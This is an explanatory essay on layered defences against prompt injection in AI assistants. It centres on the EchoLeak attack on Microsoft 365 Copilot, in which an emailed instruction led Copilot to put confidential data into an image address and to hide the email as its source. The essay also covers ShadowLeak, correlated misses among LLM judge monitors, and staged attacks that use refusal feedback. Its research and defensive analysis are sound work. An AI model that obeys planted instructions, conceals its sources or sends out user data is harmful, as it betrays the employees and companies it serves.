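Microsoft 365 Copilot searches a company's emails, files and chats to answer employees' questions. It had several layers of defence in January 2025, when researchers at Aim Security got past all of them with an attack they named EchoLeak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal material and put the most sensitive information it could find into the web address of an image. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

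| Stage | Defence in place | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Only a customer's employees could use its Copilot | The product treats links in the same way for every customer, so an attacker could study it elsewhere |
| Entry | A classifier that looks for injections | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| Persistence | None that Ravia mentions | The email stayed in the mailbox and covered many topics, so many questions would retrieve it |
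| Access to data | Copilot could read only what the employee could read | That included a lot of confidential material, which Copilot put in the same context as the email |
| Exfiltration | A filter that removed outside links from answers | It didn't recognise every way of writing a link |
| Exfiltration | A browser policy that allowed images only from listed domains | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch content from any address |
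| Detection by the user | Copilot names its sources | The email told Copilot not to mention it |

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), which relies only on public information, reports that Copilot now strips the overlooked kind of link, along with embedded images, from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations.

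Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But according to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a Q&A page from the same company, customers could already configure Copilot to ignore outside emails, though the default settings left them exposed.

Reddy and Gujral rate eight controls against each step of the EchoLeak attack. They expect that four would have prevented the theft: a list of permitted web addresses, a strict browser policy, a proxy that loads only approved images, and human approval of outside content. These ratings are theoretical, and one conflicts with their own argument. They rate a default of using only internal sources as insufficient, but they also write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects.

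The argument is more convincing than the rating, for the same reason that NVIDIA suggests processing forum posts and internal documents separately. With that separation, however, Copilot could no longer answer questions that need both the email and internal files, such as whether a supplier's offer fits the company's budget.

The browser policy would also have prevented the no-click theft if its list had contained no service that forwards requests elsewhere. An attacker would then have needed the employee to click on a link. But a browser policy would not have helped against ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, because the agent contacted the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers and the stolen data never passed through the user's browser. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

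### What is another layer worth?

The usual argument for layers is that their miss rates multiply. If three layers miss 10%, 10% and 20% of attacks, and their failures are independent, the share that gets through is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula, which multiplies together the share of attacks that each layer misses. It also criticises the common practice of recommending layers without working out how much each one helps. Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates is valid only if the layers fail independently. Otherwise, the second rate has to be the share of attacks that the second layer misses among those the first missed, and the third has to be the share that the third layer misses among those that got past the first two.

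The following table keeps the third layer independent and changes only the relationship between the first two:

| Of the attacks the first layer misses, the second misses | Attacks that get through all three | At least one success in 100 attempts | At least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 0.2% | 18% | 86% |
| 50% | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 100% | 2% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

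In the last row, the second layer stops no attacks that the first misses, and an attacker with 100 attempts does about as well as one with 1,000 attempts in the first row. Even when the layers are independent, a persistent attacker eventually gets through.

False alarms add up across layers, because any one layer can block a harmless request. Three filters that each wrongly flag 2% of harmless inputs would together flag 5.9% if their errors were independent. Filters that make the same mistakes produce fewer false alarms in total, but they also provide less protection.

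### Similar filters miss the same attacks

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks on an agent's actions fail together. The test used 1,119 sample actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Dangerous actions each misses | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
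|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Opus missed about half of the actions that Haiku missed, which corresponds to the middle row of the previous table. (The Opus figures mix two versions, because the provider sometimes answered with an older model than the one Yang had requested.)

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers,

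n = log(share that all layers miss) / log(average miss rate),

where the average is the geometric mean. Two model judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and all four judges together were worth less than two. The rules and one judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference.

A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the judges would have stopped every additional action these rules blocked anyway. Adding the original rules to three judges helped more than adding a fourth judge. In total across the four possible groups of three judges, the rules caught 86 of the actions that had got through, and the fourth judge caught 22. If referring an action to a human counts as stopping it, the totals are 31 and 21.

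Some actions are hard for any language model to judge, which explains part of the overlap. Yang estimates that part at 32% to 62%, depending on the method, and the rest is unexplained. Disguised commands fooled two judges at once less often than other commands did, so they seem unlikely to explain the rest.

A fixed rule can fail in different cases from a model because it doesn't interpret the text. A plausible excuse for deleting a database may convince two models, but it has no effect on a rule that blocks the delete command. A rule misses any dangerous command that its author didn't foresee, though a model may recognise what the command does. Microsoft (2025) therefore backs up its classifiers and marked-up prompts with permissions and blocks on certain outgoing links, which work whatever the model does. EchoLeak shows that the protection a rule gives depends heavily on whether it covers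 every route.

Yang's results don't show that every set of rules is worth adding. The rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection they had not been written for. The rules and the judges also missed too few of the same actions to prove that they fail independently. More importantly, nobody in this test was trying to evade the checks. An attacker who knows the rules can write a command that none of them matches and then concentrate on fooling the judge.

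### Do combined defences work in tests?

Some claims about combined defences have very little evidence behind them. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) simulates attackers who extract a company's secrets through a series of innocent-looking questions. It reports that a combination of defences prevented complete theft in over 95% of attack conversations, but it doesn't say how many conversations were tested or how often part of a secret leaked. The introduction refers to an evaluation in a Section 4.5 that the paper doesn't contain, and the costs of each defence are rated only as low, medium or high. The paper also gives inconsistent results for its attack detector. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector catches 96% of attacks according to the introduction and 75% according to the results table.

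A much stronger test comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*. They tried 13 defences alone and in combinations of up to four, mostly on AgentDojo tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Each setup faced 240 attacks and 40 ordinary tasks:

| Defences | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Average time per task | Tokens used, compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
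| None | 13.3% | 80.0% | 15 seconds | 1.0 |
| Markers around outside text; fewer tools | 0.4% | 77.5% | 23 seconds | 0.6 |
| Paraphrasing; extraction of relevant text | 11.3% | 50.0% | 250 seconds | 1.5 |
| Checks on tool calls; removal of commands from results | 0.0% | 50.0% | 935 seconds | 3.0 |
| Spotlighting; two ways of cleaning results; checks on tool calls | 0.0% | 5.0% | 11 seconds | 3.1 |

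The stack of four defences stopped every attack, but the agent completed only two of the 40 tasks. This stack would look like the safest choice if judged by attack success rate alone. Combining markers with fewer tools was nearly as safe and left the agent almost as useful as it was without defences. With two other models, however, this combination reduced task completion by 15 percentage points instead of 2.5.

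Chen and colleagues then designed attacks for three of the stacks and made 100 attempts against each. The success rate rose to 8% for both the stack of four and the combination of markers and fewer tools. Without any defence, the same attacks had succeeded 14% and 18% of the time, respectively. The stack of four blocked far more ordinary work than the lighter combination but was no safer against an attacker who knew which defences were in place.

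The stack of four defences failed 38 ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues traced 30 of these failures to defences interfering with each other and six to a single defence. In one test, an agent had to copy the title "Help me" into a file. Spotlighting added marker characters to the title, which made it long enough for the next defence to examine. That defence removed "Help" because it looked like a command, so the agent wrote only "me". Reversing the order of the two defences solved the problem.

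Defences also conflicted when one changed a file's identifier, so that the agent could no longer open the file, or when one deleted evidence that a later check needed. Keeping a record of where each piece of cleaned text came from raised the share of tasks the agent completed with the stack in place from 5% to 35%, and the original attacks still failed.

Combining defences doesn't have to slow an agent down much. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested signed messages between agents, text cleaning at each handover, restricted permissions and monitoring for unusual behaviour. Together they reduced the success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%. In a workflow with six agents and 15 messages, they added 225 milliseconds to a total of 4.8 seconds. Some of the remaining successes were adaptive attacks that hid instructions in formats the checks didn't recognise.

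One well-placed rule sometimes works better than several layers of defence. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an output filter alone prevented every leak of planted secrets in 15,000 attacks. A combination of defences that relied on the model's own behaviour still leaked, although its worst leak was far less serious than the worst leak from any of those defences alone. The filter's task was easy because the developers knew exactly which secrets to look for. A filter can't search as precisely for "anything confidential" in a company's email.

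According to the same paper, short tests can make a defence look stronger than it is. When the user's request was repeated after untrusted text, the leak rate was 0.4% over 25 rounds of attacks but 3.8% after 277 rounds, and the worst leak had gone from trivial to almost complete.

### What do refusals reveal about the layers?

Reconnaissance can greatly reduce the protection that several layers provide. Suppose an attacker faces the three independent layers from the earlier example and gets the same refusal whichever one blocks the attempt. Each attempt has to beat all three at once, which takes an average of

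1 / 0.002 = 500 attempts.

If the attacker can see which layer blocked an attempt, they can solve one layer, keep what worked and move on to the next. That takes an average of

1/0.1 + 1/0.1 + 1/0.2 = 25 attempts.

The comparison assumes that a trick that gets past one layer still works when the attacker combines it with tricks for the others. This isn't always true, but it was for EchoLeak, where Aim's researchers could see at each step what still blocked the attack. They first found wording that the injection classifier missed, then a kind of link that got through the output filter but needed a click. They replaced the link with an image, but the browser policy blocked it. They then searched the permitted domains and found one route that required the user to accept an invitation, and later another that required no action from the user.

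McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, found a similar weakness in filters meant to stop people from getting dangerous information from a model. Their own pipeline, which checked both requests and answers, reduced the success rate of existing attacks to zero on one set of harmful requests. A staged attack on the pipeline succeeded 71% of the time without access to its internal workings. These attacks were jailbreaks, so the rate may not apply to prompt injection.

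Chen and colleagues told an attacking model the order of an agent's defences and gave it the results of its earlier attempts, which could show whether a filter had caught the injection and which tools the agent had called. With up to five attempts per task, the model got past each of the three stacks of defences, but on only one of the eight to ten tasks it tried against each stack. They didn't repeat the search without the feedback, so we don't know how much the feedback helped.

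The wording of a refusal can also leak information. Balashov and colleagues point out that "I cannot provide that information" suggests the model has the information, while "I don't know" suggests it doesn't. A refusal reveals as much as an answer if its wording reliably depends on the secret. The researchers calculate that if a secret contains H bits and each response reveals at most b bits, an attacker needs at least H/b responses. A random nine-digit code contains about 30 bits, so an attacker who learns one bit at a time needs at least 30 responses.

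General error messages can also hide from an attacker which layer blocked a request. If the internal log records the layer, defenders could still see that someone is getting further with each attempt. Response times may reveal the layer anyway, because a filter that blocks a message before the model reads it will usually respond faster than a check on the finished answer.

Some layers can't be hidden. Anyone who uses an assistant can see which links it leaves in its answers. A browser also has to receive the list of permitted domains to enforce it, so any Copilot user could have looked up the entry that made EchoLeak possible.
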